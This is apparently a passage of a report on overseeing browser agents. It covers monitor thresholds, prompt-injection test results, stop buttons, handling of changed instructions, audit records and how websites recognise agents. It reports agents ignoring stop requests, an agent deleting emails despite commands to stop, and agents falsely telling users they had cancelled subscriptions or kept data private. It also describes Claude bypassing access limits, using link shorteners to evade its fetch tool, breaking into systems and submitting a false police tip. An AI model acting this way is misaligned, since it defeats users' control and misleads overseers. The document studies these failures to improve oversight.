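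A user would notice the false alarms well before seeing a real one. If they are independent, the chance of at least one in a task with 40 harmless actions is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

One in three price comparisons would then include a needless block. The same calculation shows why Anthropic added a second stage to its reviewer. The table assumes that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that the monitor checks every action.

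| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms per real one | 40-action tasks with a needless block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 105 | 33% |
| Anthropic's quick decision alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 910 | 97% |
| Anthropic's two stages together | 83% | 0.4% | 48 | 15% |

With the quick decision alone, the reviewer would needlessly block at least one action in nearly every task. The second stage makes the reviewer usable, but it also lets through ten more of every 100 overreaching actions.

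These figures also make it hard to interpret how often a monitor intervenes. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions included a block, which Anthropic took as evidence that the reviewer was useful. That may be right, but with a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session in which the reviewer checked 26 harmless actions would also have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Setting the threshold

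Many monitors produce a score, and the provider chooses how high it must be before the monitor intervenes. A low threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. The best setting depends on how serious each kind of error is.

Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the monitor knows. Let $H$ be the cost of allowing a harmful action and $C$ the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping the action is worthwhile when $pH > (1-p)C$, which means

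$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose an interruption costs the user 20 cents' worth of time, and ordering the wrong phone costs €20 in postage and trouble. The monitor should then interrupt an order if the chance of a mistake is above about 1%. A wrong search costs perhaps five cents' worth of time, so the monitor should interrupt a search only if the chance is above 80%. A single threshold for both would either interrupt too many searches or let bad orders through.

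Consequential actions also tend to go wrong more often than one time in 10,000. If one order in 100 were wrong, about half of the example monitor's alarms about orders would be correct. Checking only the three most consequential actions in a 40-action task would cut the chance of a needless block from 33% to 3%. Claude Code's fixed rules similarly keep harmless actions away from the reviewer. But someone has to decide beforehand which actions are harmless, and that isn't always obvious on the web.

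The monitor's response also affects the calculation, because it determines $C$. The user may lose only a few seconds if a false alarm makes the agent try another route, but they lose the whole comparison if it ends the task. At a 1% false-alarm rate per action, a third of 40-action tasks would end that way. A provider can therefore set a much lower threshold for raising an alarm when the response is mild.

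### How often prompt injection succeeds

Published success rates for prompt injection have fallen substantially. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards.

For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic used professional red-teamers, whose job is to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it, and tested the model in 129 web environments kept out of its training. VentureBeat reports that the red-teamers hijacked the browser agent at a rate of 31% before safeguards. Skilled people may be better attackers than the automated attacker, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than its predecessor.

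In July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser results, which also cover 129 scenarios, probably the same ones. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without Auto mode's safeguards and never with them. Without safeguards, attacks on the smaller Sonnet 5 succeeded only 0.93% of the time.

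Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each scenario counts once and attacks worked 2% of the time, a test of this size would still record no successes about 7% of the time. The Decoder also doesn't say whether the 3.7% refers to individual attempts or to scenarios in which any attempt worked. An attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate suggests, so the fall from 31% may partly reflect a different way of counting.

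Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic hired, ran another test in July with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. An attempt succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as fraud or leaking sensitive data.

| Models tested | Success rate without an action reviewer | Success rate with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
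| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For the Claude models, 0.09% is about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so the test could hardly show whether the reviewer helped. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's reviewer prevented roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is stronger evidence that a monitor can help. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer soon afterwards.

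Two features of the test may have affected the comparison between the companies. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and reused them unchanged. This could have favored Claude if Anthropic had already fixed the weaknesses they relied on, or OpenAI if the attacks worked best on Claude models. The test also used a plain connection to Chrome instead of either company's own browser extension, whose safeguards might have changed the results.

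Both companies have released newer models since then. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's November system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on prompt injection, so the July figures aren't the latest.

Every test page contained an attack, so these rates are not the chance that an ordinary shopping task goes wrong. Suppose one ordinary web page in 10,000 contained an attack. An agent that reads 20 pages per task would meet one about once in 500 tasks. If 3.7% of attacks succeeded, the agent would follow the attacker's instructions in about one task in 13,500. A single customer might never experience this, but a provider whose agents carried out a million such tasks a day would have about 74 of them hijacked. That is a good reason to add safeguards even to a model that resists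 most attacks.

The Trajectory Labs test also wouldn't count a page that persuaded the agent to recommend the wrong shop, because the agent would have done nothing irreversible.

Newer models don't improve in every respect, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the company's product safeguards, the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model has become more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste. Users who want an agent to consider an emailed offer may therefore be safer typing the shop's name and the price than pasting the whole email.

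## Stopping an agent, taking over and changing the instructions

A monitor blocks only what it detects as wrong, but a user who sees the agent heading for the refurbished phone at shop B can pause the agent, stop its current action, cancel the task, take over the browser or send a new instruction. Products label more than one of these options "Stop", even though they leave the task in different states.

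Suppose the user intervenes when the agent has all four shops open in tabs, a phone in the basket at shop A and a half-filled address form at shop C. The browser is signed in to shop A, and the user has scheduled the same comparison to run every morning.

| Intervention | What it halts | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | New actions, until the user resumes | Everything, though prices and stock may change in the meantime |
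| Stop the current action | One click, or one way of working | The task itself, which the agent may continue by another route |
| Cancel the task | All further work on it | The basket, the sign-in and often the tabs; probably tomorrow's scheduled run |
| Take over | The agent's actions while the user works | Everything, plus whatever the user changes before handing back |
| Send a new instruction | Nothing, unless the agent acts on it | Everything, including work done under the old instruction |

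Canceling doesn't normally empty the basket, because the shop stores it. If the user starts again the next day, the agent may add a second phone to the one already there. The address form is less predictable, since some shops save what a visitor types before the visitor submits it.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that halts them "in a safe state". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects that lawmakers rarely specify what a safe state is. A shopping agent probably doesn't count as high-risk under the Act, but the objection applies to it too. Halting the agent before payment is safe, but halting it between the payment and the shop's confirmation page leaves the user unsure whether the purchase went through.

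### Two Stop buttons in Gemini Spark

Gemini Spark has one Stop button for browsing and another for the task. If the user presses Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini stops browsing there and tries to work out how to continue. It may open a remote browser, use a different tool or abandon the task, according to Google. To cancel the task, the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box. The buttons still worked this way in late October 2026.

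The first button suits someone who just wants their browser back, but it is a poor choice for someone who has seen the agent pick the wrong phone. The agent still has the same goal and misunderstanding, and it may now be working in a browser the user isn't looking at.

Spark's behavior is also easy to misunderstand because Chrome's ordinary auto browse is simpler. Google says that pressing Stop in the side panel or closing the tab the agent is using ends an auto browse task. A user who knows this could reasonably expect the same button to end a Spark task. Google doesn't say what happens if someone closes the tab during a Spark task, so pressing Stop in the text box is safer.

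Schedules have a separate pause button. Turning Spark off pauses every task and schedule, but turning it on again resumes them automatically. If a user turns Spark off to end a price comparison for a phone, buys the phone elsewhere, and turns Spark on again a month later, the agent could resume the comparison. Tasks already in progress still finish after a user cancels the subscription.

Closing the conversation or the laptop doesn't stop OpenAI's cloud browser, so the user has to stop the task in ChatGPT or take over the browser. Perez describes this as a general problem with AI agents, where stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

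### After the user presses Stop

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes what the program that connects a model to its tools should do once it accepts a stop request. It should start no new actions, send no new requests to the model, and stop any helper agents. It should withdraw any open approval request, since a late click on "Allow" could otherwise still run the step. It should also tell the model accurately what happened.

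Joshi's own program, which runs agents on a desktop computer, failed the last requirement. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, the program immediately reported that it had aborted the command. But in all three trials, the command kept running and finished its work.

The equivalent in a browser would be pressing Stop just after the agent clicks "Place order" for a phone. The browser can stop loading the next page, but the shop may already have the order. If the program records the click as aborted and the user later tells the agent to carry on, the agent may buy a second phone. When a crash leaves it unclear whether an action went through, Joshi recommends marking it "outcome unknown, check before repeating". The same label would suit an interrupted order, because it would prompt the agent to look at the order history before trying again.

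Users also have to be able to reach the stop control. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw was deleting emails from her inbox although she had told it to ask first. It continued despite repeated commands to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Yue said the agent had lost the original instruction when the program condensed a long conversation into a summary. PC Gamer reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

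### Whether models obey a request to stop

Typing "stop" into a conversation only sends the model more text, which it may not act on. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this with agents that were checking a server's health. Partway through, the agent received a notice to halt, either in the output of a command or as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never stopped in 40 trials. They ignored the notice when it was in the output. When it was in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but finished the remaining checks first. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the notice was in the output.

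Munirathinam then had the surrounding program end the run as soon as the notice appeared. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 28 of 120 when the model decided whether to stop. The result is expected because stopping didn't depend on the model, which is also why a Stop button should work this way.

Newer models comply with requests to stop much more often. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted such requests into recorded software tasks and gave seven models a way to verify that each request came from a trusted operator. The test closest to a user typing in a chat added "Stop now, please" as the next user message in 50 real programming sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 had no failures. Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller open model, failed to comply 18.2% of the time.

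Models with no way to verify a request to stop tended either to ignore genuine requests or to obey fake ones. On a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5 carried on after 23% of genuine requests but obeyed only one of 32 fakes planted in files by the researchers. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried on after 4% of genuine requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes. A web agent faces the same problem, because a shop could write "The user has canceled this task" on its page to end a comparison before the agent reaches a cheaper competitor. A stop button that bypasses the model avoids this problem because text on a page cannot trigger it.

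Neither study used a browser, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of web agents. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), other benchmarks include shopping tasks, but they measure whether an agent gives up on its own when it should, so they provide little evidence of whether it obeys its user.

### Fifteen seconds to react

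Even a perfect Stop button takes effect only when someone presses it. If an agent acts every $s$ seconds and the user needs $r$ seconds to notice a mistake and react, the agent takes

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{r}{s} \right\rfloor$$

further actions in the meantime. With an action every five seconds and a user who needs fifteen, that makes three. Suppose the agent doesn't ask before it pays:

| Time | Agent | User |
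|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Adds the refurbished phone to the basket | Is looking at another window |
| 5 s | Opens the basket | Sees the word "renewed" |
| 10 s | Goes to the checkout | Looks for the Stop button |
| 15 s | Places the order | Presses Stop |

The outcome depends on which click arrives first. A slower agent gives the user more time to stop it. The agents observed in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) took 12 to 13 seconds per step, so the same user would have stopped one after it had opened the basket. But agents are getting faster. With Shopify's tools, the whole checkout took about ten seconds in the company's test, and the user would have pressed Stop five seconds too late.

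Fifteen seconds is also probably too short for taking over a remote browser. To take over Spark's remote browser, the user opens the task's panel, opens the browser, moves the pointer over it and clicks "Take over task" twice.

Even a user who reacts quickly can't stop a mistake that only becomes visible when the agent takes an irreversible action. If the agent sends an email to the wrong person, for example, the user may not see anything wrong until the email has gone. Asking for confirmation avoids this problem because the agent waits for the user's answer before acting, whether that takes fifteen seconds or fifteen hours.

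Stopping an agent works much better against damage that builds up gradually. If an agent deletes one email every five seconds, a user who stops it after fifteen seconds loses three or four emails out of perhaps thousands.

### What the user can undo

How much a late stop matters depends on whether the user can reverse what has already happened.

| Action | Can the user reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Adding a phone to a basket | Yes, by removing it |
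| Filling in a form without submitting it | Usually, unless the site has saved the text |
| Creating a calendar event | Yes, though the guests may already have had an invitation |
| Moving an email to the trash | Usually, until the email service empties the trash |
| Placing an order | Often, until it ships; after that, only by returning the goods |
| Starting a subscription | Usually for the future, but not always for the first payment |
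| Sending a message | Rarely, and not once someone has read it |
| Giving a site personal data | No; the site may delete its copy on request, but others may have one |

When Spark changes something in one of Google's own services, such as Gmail or Calendar, its confirmation links to that service, where the user can correct the change.

Users can also ask the agent to reverse its own mistake, but they should check that it has done so. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on canceling subscriptions on sites that put obstacles in the way, such as an exit survey or an offer to pause instead. Nine of the models succeeded every time. In 184 of the 440 failed attempts, the agent told the user that it had canceled the subscription. More than half of these false reports came from one very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, so the rate is weak evidence about leading products. This kind of failure still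 matters because a user who believes the report will keep paying.

The models treated "Please cancel my subscription" as a refusal of a discount or a pause only if the user had ruled out such offers in advance. Someone cancelling an unwanted phone protection plan should therefore tell the agent to decline any alternatives.

### Taking over and handing back

In Chrome, the user takes over by clicking "Take over task" on the agent's tab and hands control back by clicking "Give back task" in the side panel. Spark's remote browser has a similar button labeled "Go back to Gemini". The user can open ChatGPT's cloud browser through a link on a phone or computer, and ChatGPT offers the link without being asked when it gets stuck.

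Cloudflare, which also runs browsers in the cloud for other companies' software, has published the steps behind such a handoff. In Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, the automated program is a script:

1. The script reaches something it can't do, such as a sign-in page that requires a code.
2. It starts listening for a signal that the handoff is over.
3. It requests a link to a live view of the browser and sends the link to a person.
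4. It sends a handoff command with instructions, such as "Please log in", and waits.
5. The person opens the link, does the work and selects "Done" or "Failed".
6. The signal arrives, and the script learns whether the handoff succeeded, failed or ran out of time.
7. The script continues, or gives up.

The developer can set how long the script waits, up to 30 minutes. Without a limit, it waits indefinitely. The link has its own time limit, five minutes by default, so it can expire while the script is still waiting. In Cloudflare's own example, the script waits ten minutes for someone to sign in but the link lasts only five, so a person who opens the message after seven minutes may find that the link has expired.

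"Done" also indicates only that the person believes they have finished. If they signed in and changed the delivery address, the script won't detect the new address unless it reads the page again. Cloudflare describes a second method, in which the script checks the page for evidence, such as a username that appears only after sign-in. This is a better test of whether the sign-in worked, but it suits only tasks with an obvious sign of success. A careful developer could use both methods.

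Handing control back to the agent causes problems for the person too. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that users should be able to see clearly whether automation has resumed, and that the design should make it impossible to forget to switch it back on. Someone who signs in to shop A on their phone and puts the phone away may assume the agent is comparing prices again when it is still waiting for them to press a button.

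Many people who take over from an agent don't hand control back. Guo and colleagues recorded 20 people each doing 20 web tasks with an agent, and sorted them by how often and how late they intervened and whether they returned control. "Hands-off" users rarely stepped in. "Takeover" users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent, while "collaborative" users made short corrections, usually earlier, and then gave control back.

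People intervened when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or found a page too awkward to use. Some took over before anything went wrong, because they had already seen the agent fail at the task. Others intervened because they had only just worked out what they wanted. For example, one user asked the agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, then realized they had a preference after watching it choose.

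### InterruptBench

A user who has changed their mind can send a new instruction instead of taking over. In Spark, they type it into the task's conversation. Joshi explains that some programs pass the message to the model at its next step, while others hold it until the agent has finished its current work. With the second design, "Actually, I need 512 GB" could reach the model after the 256 GB phone is in the basket.

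In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well web agents adapt to such messages. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. It covers changed instructions but not requests to stop.

The researchers took tasks with known answers and used Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite each one so that the first request was wrong or incomplete and a later message corrected it. They checked the results by hand. The later messages made three kinds of change. In an addition, the user supplies a missing detail, such as the storage size. In a revision, the user corrects a mistake, such as the wrong phone model. In a retraction, the user drops a requirement, such as a particular color.

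Each agent first did the task with only the original request. The researchers then replayed that run, inserted the new message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. They measured success by the number of actions the agent needed after the message:

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\tau_i \le k]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions between the message and success in task $i$. The term in the sum is 1 if the agent succeeds within $k$ actions and 0 otherwise, so $SR(10)$ is the share of tasks completed within ten actions of the message.

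The first column of results below shows success within 30 actions after a single addition. The other columns come from a separate test in which the original request differed from the user's real goal in three ways, and the agent received none, one, two or all three of the corrections.

| Model | One addition | No corrections | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
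| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 5% | 19% | 33% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 26% | 4% | 12% | 19% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

Agents mostly adapted within about ten actions. After an addition to the instructions, Opus had reached roughly 50% by then and gained only five more points over the next twenty actions. At five seconds per action, a user could check after a minute whether the agent had taken in the change. This pattern may be partly due to short tasks, since the runs averaged only 10 to 15 actions.

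Additions clearly helped, since Opus would have met the user's real goal in 13% of the tasks without the message. Revisions mattered more, because an agent working from a wrong request almost never got the right answer by luck. Retractions made less difference to success, because a phone that meets an unnecessary requirement is often still acceptable. They did help agents finish sooner.

The interruptions in the last three columns improved the agents' work because every message contained information without which the task couldn't succeed, so these results don't show that frequent interruptions help in general. DeepSeek's score fell from 35 tasks to 34 with the third correction. This could easily be chance, though Zou and colleagues interpret it as later messages interfering with earlier ones.

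The study also can't show how much harm a late change does, because it has no runs in which the agent received the full, correct request at the start. Some of the tasks Opus failed may be ones it would have failed anyway. For the same reason, users can't learn from the study whether to correct an agent or cancel the task and start again.

Zou and colleagues varied the timing of the message. Opus did slightly better when the message came later, succeeding 47% of the time when it came 20% of the way through and 57% of the time when it came 80% of the way through. They report that smaller models did worse with later messages, but the evidence is weak because Haiku and DeepSeek have identical published scores on every website at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

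An agent may accept a change of plan but fail to update the work it has already done. In one case, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a different starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old address in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the phone comparison, an agent could accept the change to 512 GB and still compare the 256 GB prices in its notes, or leave the 256 GB phone in the basket.

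All six models date from 2025, and no results for newer ones appear to have been published. Current agents probably adapt better. A user who changes an instruction late in a task should still check the basket as well as the agent's reply, because the agent may mention the new storage size while the basket holds the old one.

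## Records of what the agent did, and who can check them

If the agent orders the wrong phone and the user only notices when it arrives, it is too late to stop or correct the agent. The user needs to know whether the agent misread a page, the shop misdescribed the phone or the request was unclear, since the answer may affect who refunds the money. Unlike a trace, which helps a user follow a task, an audit record needs enough evidence to convince someone who wasn't there and may have a reason to disagree, such as a shop or a bank.

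### A record of the wrong purchase

Suppose the user wrote, "Buy the cheapest new Samsung Galaxy S24 Plus with 256 GB, for no more than €700 including delivery, and ask me before you pay." A week later, a refurbished phone arrives from shop B. A full record of the task, with invented details, might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | 09:02:10, the full request, with the user's permission settings |
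| Software | Versions of the agent and its model; the user's own Chrome |
| Pages as the agent received them | Text and screenshots of 14 pages, including shop B's at 09:03:41: "Galaxy S24 Plus, 256 GB, Renewed, €559" |
| Actions | 27 actions with times, including a note at 09:03:48: "B: 559, new, free delivery" |
| Approval | 09:05:20, request: "Samsung Galaxy S24 Plus, 256 GB, €559, shop B"; 09:05:31, user chose "Allow" |
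| Final state | 09:05:36, shop B's confirmation page: one Galaxy S24 Plus, Renewed, €559 |

The easiest way to find the cause is to work backwards from the order. It matches the seller and price that the user approved, so the agent didn't switch phones after the approval. The approval request left out the phone's condition, so the user couldn't have noticed the mistake there. The agent's note describes the phone as new, but seven seconds earlier the agent had received a page with the word "Renewed" on it. The user asked for the right thing and the shop described its phone accurately, so the mistake began when the agent misread the listing.

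A change to one entry could point to a different cause.

| If the record contained this instead | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An instruction without the word "new" | An unclear request |
| A product page without "Renewed", then a confirmation page with it | The shop's description, or a change to the page after the agent read it |
| Hidden text telling agents to list renewed phones as new | Manipulation |
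| "Renewed" in the screenshot but not in the text version | An agent that worked from the text and never received the word |
| An approval request that included "Renewed" | A user who didn't read the request, or didn't know what the word meant |
| No approval request | An agent that exceeded its instructions |

Most of these distinctions depend on the stored pages. The shop may since have edited or removed the listing, and an address alone won't bring back the old version. Knowing the software version lets the provider run the stored pages through the same model and see whether it repeats the mistake. The provider may have to do this several times, because a model can respond differently to identical input.

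The program that controls the browser should write the record, because it can directly log which button it clicked and which page the site returned. If the model writes the entries, its mistakes go into the record, as when Magentic-UI's trace listed three items in a cart that held two.

The provider may also be a party to the dispute, in which case the user needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record. One standard technique is to chain the entries together with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all:

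$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and the bars mean that the program joins the previous code to the new entry before computing the next code. If the provider emails the last code to the user when the task ends, anyone can later recompute the chain. Changing "Renewed" to "New" in one stored page would change every code after it. But the chain can't show that an entry was wrong from the start, or that the program never recorded an approval.

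### What Chrome and OpenAI's extension keep

According to Google, Chrome adds the sites its agent visits to the user's ordinary browsing history and marks them with an icon. Gemini Apps Activity stores the conversation separately, and the user can delete either record. Together, the two records would show the user's instruction and the pages visited, which is enough to show that the agent skipped a shop. The history wouldn't show what a page contained at the time, such as the word "Renewed" on shop B's page last Tuesday.

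If Gemini Spark moves to a remote browser partway through a task, the browsing data may be in two places. A user who checks only the laptop's history could conclude that the agent looked at two shops when it looked at four.

In instructions from June 2026, OpenAI says it doesn't store a separate, complete record of what its Chrome extension does. It stores browsing activity only when it becomes part of the conversation, for example as text the agent reads from a page, a screenshot, a summary or a tool call (a command the model sends to the browser). This record could be more useful in a dispute than a list of addresses, because it may include the text of shop B's listing. But if the agent clicks "Place order" and finishes without reading the confirmation page, the most important page may be missing.

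Neither company's instructions mention recording the model's version. A careful user can fill some of the gaps by saving a screenshot of the listing before approving a purchase and keeping the shop's confirmation email. The email is especially good evidence because the agent had no part in writing it.

A provider that runs the browser on its own computers could record every screen. An employer might want these recordings, since a manager may have to explain a payment that an employee's agent made months ago. But the recordings would greatly reduce users' privacy. Google's AI Pro plan allows up to 20 auto browse tasks a day. At 23 steps per task, about the average for GPT-5.4 in the WebMall tests, one screenshot per step would produce 460 a day, or about 168,000 a year, for someone who used the full allowance. Many would show addresses, past orders or messages unrelated to the task. An employer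 with access to them might learn about an employee's health from a pharmacy page that happened to be open.

Removing personal details before storing the record helps, but it can also remove evidence. If a filter like PrivWeb deletes the delivery address, nobody can use the record to check whether the agent sent the phone to the right place. Another option is to keep the screenshots until the phone's return period ends, and after that keep only the instruction, the approvals and the order. This would work for a refurbished phone, which the buyer will probably notice within days, but less well for a protection plan that the buyer first notices on a bank statement four months later.

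### The agent's own report

A user without a good record may ask the agent what happened. The model that made the mistake then answers from whatever remains in its context. In the example, the agent's note describes the phone as new, so the agent could report in good faith that it had bought a new one.

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, compared agents' reports with independent records of what they had done. The study, from September 2026, concerned private information that a website can infer from an agent's clicks. Every session began with an instruction not to tell any website about the user's other accounts or personal details. The agent then did two tasks:

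1. On one site, it read a record containing a private fact, for example that the user had a Plus subscription.
2. On a second site, it had to open a help page. The site offered a guide for each subscription plan as well as a general one, and any of them would complete the task.

When an agent opened the Plus guide, the second site's access log recorded the request, and the site's operator could infer the user's plan from it. The researchers counted this as a leak. The second site contained no hidden instructions or requests for this information.

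An agent might open the Plus guide for some other reason, such as its position on the page. Shahriar and colleagues therefore shuffled the options, varied the private fact, and ran "cold" sessions in which the agent skipped the first task and knew nothing about the user's plan. Their main measure subtracts one rate from the other:

$$LS = 100 \times (p_{\text{loaded}} - p_{\text{cold}})$$

Here $p_{\text{loaded}}$ is how often agents that had read the fact chose the matching option, and $p_{\text{cold}}$ is how often agents that hadn't read it chose the same option. The six models' average scores ranged from 53 to 66 percentage points.

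The agent carried a private fact in 7,630 sessions and revealed it in 61.1% of them. It chose the general option in 31.2% of these sessions, compared with 87.2% of the sessions in which it carried none. In 1,383 sessions, the agent noted beforehand that it wouldn't share the fact, but it still revealed it in 56.7% of them.

In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent later falsely assured the user that it hadn't disclosed any personal details or account information. The 34.5% includes only explicit, unqualified statements. In one session, Claude Sonnet 5 opened the guide for Premium subscribers, then told the user that it had used the plan's name only internally, to pick the right guide.

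Claude never typed the plan's name into the site, so its statement was true in a narrow sense. But a user who wanted to know what the site could have learned got the wrong answer. Many people would probably make the same mistake.

The value of such an assurance also depends on how often agents give it when nothing has leaked. Suppose they gave it every time, which is the most favorable assumption. The share of assurances that were false would then be

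$$\frac{0.611 \times 0.345}{0.611 \times 0.345 + 0.389 \times 1} \approx 0.35$$

More than a third of the assurances in this test would still be false. The test sites were simple, invented ones, and every second site offered the agent an option that matched the secret. The share would be much lower on ordinary websites if they rarely offered such options. Leaks varied a great deal with the kind of information. Agents almost never revealed which bank the user had an account with, a difference of only 2.6 points from the cold sessions, but they usually revealed details such as the user's job or subscription plan.

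Shahriar and colleagues recommend checking an agent's assurances against the actions it took. In their study, the website's access log made this possible, but users normally can't see a shop's log. The agent's notes are a poor substitute and may contain sensitive information. Even when the first task didn't require the private fact, agents wrote it in their notes in 25.5% of sessions.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

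Even a complete record is of little use until someone reads it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described actions Claude shouldn't have taken on real websites and servers. Claude took them during the company's own tests and internal work, not on customers' tasks.

Anthropic sorted the cases into four kinds. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching pages. Anthropic judged the cases found so far to have done minimal harm and described most of them as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

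On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

The police first heard of this from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The website had stored the tip for more than two months, and Anthropic presumably had a transcript of the session for just as long.

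Such cases can be hard to find, as an earlier investigation by the company showed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a group of transcripts that the search had missed. Staff discovered that group in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

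Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found no other incident as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 77 working years to review them, so a company with this many records has little choice but to use AI. The method can still miss an incident if the first scan doesn't flag the transcript or Claude misjudges it.

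Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic didn't name the organizations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. The Philadelphia case is easier to verify because the police found the tip in their own records and commented publicly. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

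### How a website can recognize an agent

A shop has its own record of each order, which neither the user nor the agent's provider can edit. But the shop may not know that an agent placed the order, because an agent that works in the user's own Chrome can look much like the user.

Some agents identify themselves with signed requests. The technical standard is RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, and an emerging system called Web Bot Auth applies it to bots. It works roughly like this:

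1. The provider creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. When the agent requests a page, its browser lists the parts of the request it will sign, such as the shop's domain, and adds the time and the name of the key.
3. It signs this list with the secret key and sends the signature along with the request.
4. The shop uses the published key to check that the signature is genuine and recent.

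A bot can easily give a false name, but it can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests, so a shop can confirm that a visit came from OpenAI. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses similar signatures to help shops recognize approved shopping agents.

The signature is much weaker evidence about the purchase itself. A signature that covers only the domain and the time doesn't establish what was in the order, what the user asked for, or whether they approved the phone. If a malicious review hijacked the agent, the agent's order would still have a valid signature.

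Signing is voluntary, so some websites will want to recognize agents that don't sign. *FP-Agent* tested two ways to do this. The first uses the browser's fingerprint, a combination of details such as screen size, fonts and time zone. The second uses behavior, including how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. The researchers built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They recorded 1,000 visits by each of seven agents and 546 visits by 56 students, then trained a program to identify each visitor as a person or one of the seven agents.

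| Information used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 |
| Behavior | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Fingerprints worked less well partly because three agents that ran locally, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, had the same fingerprint on a Mac. Agents were easier to tell apart by their behavior. Claude normally filled in a text field all at once without pressing any keys, while ChatGPT agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. People typed far more slowly and irregularly than any of the agents.

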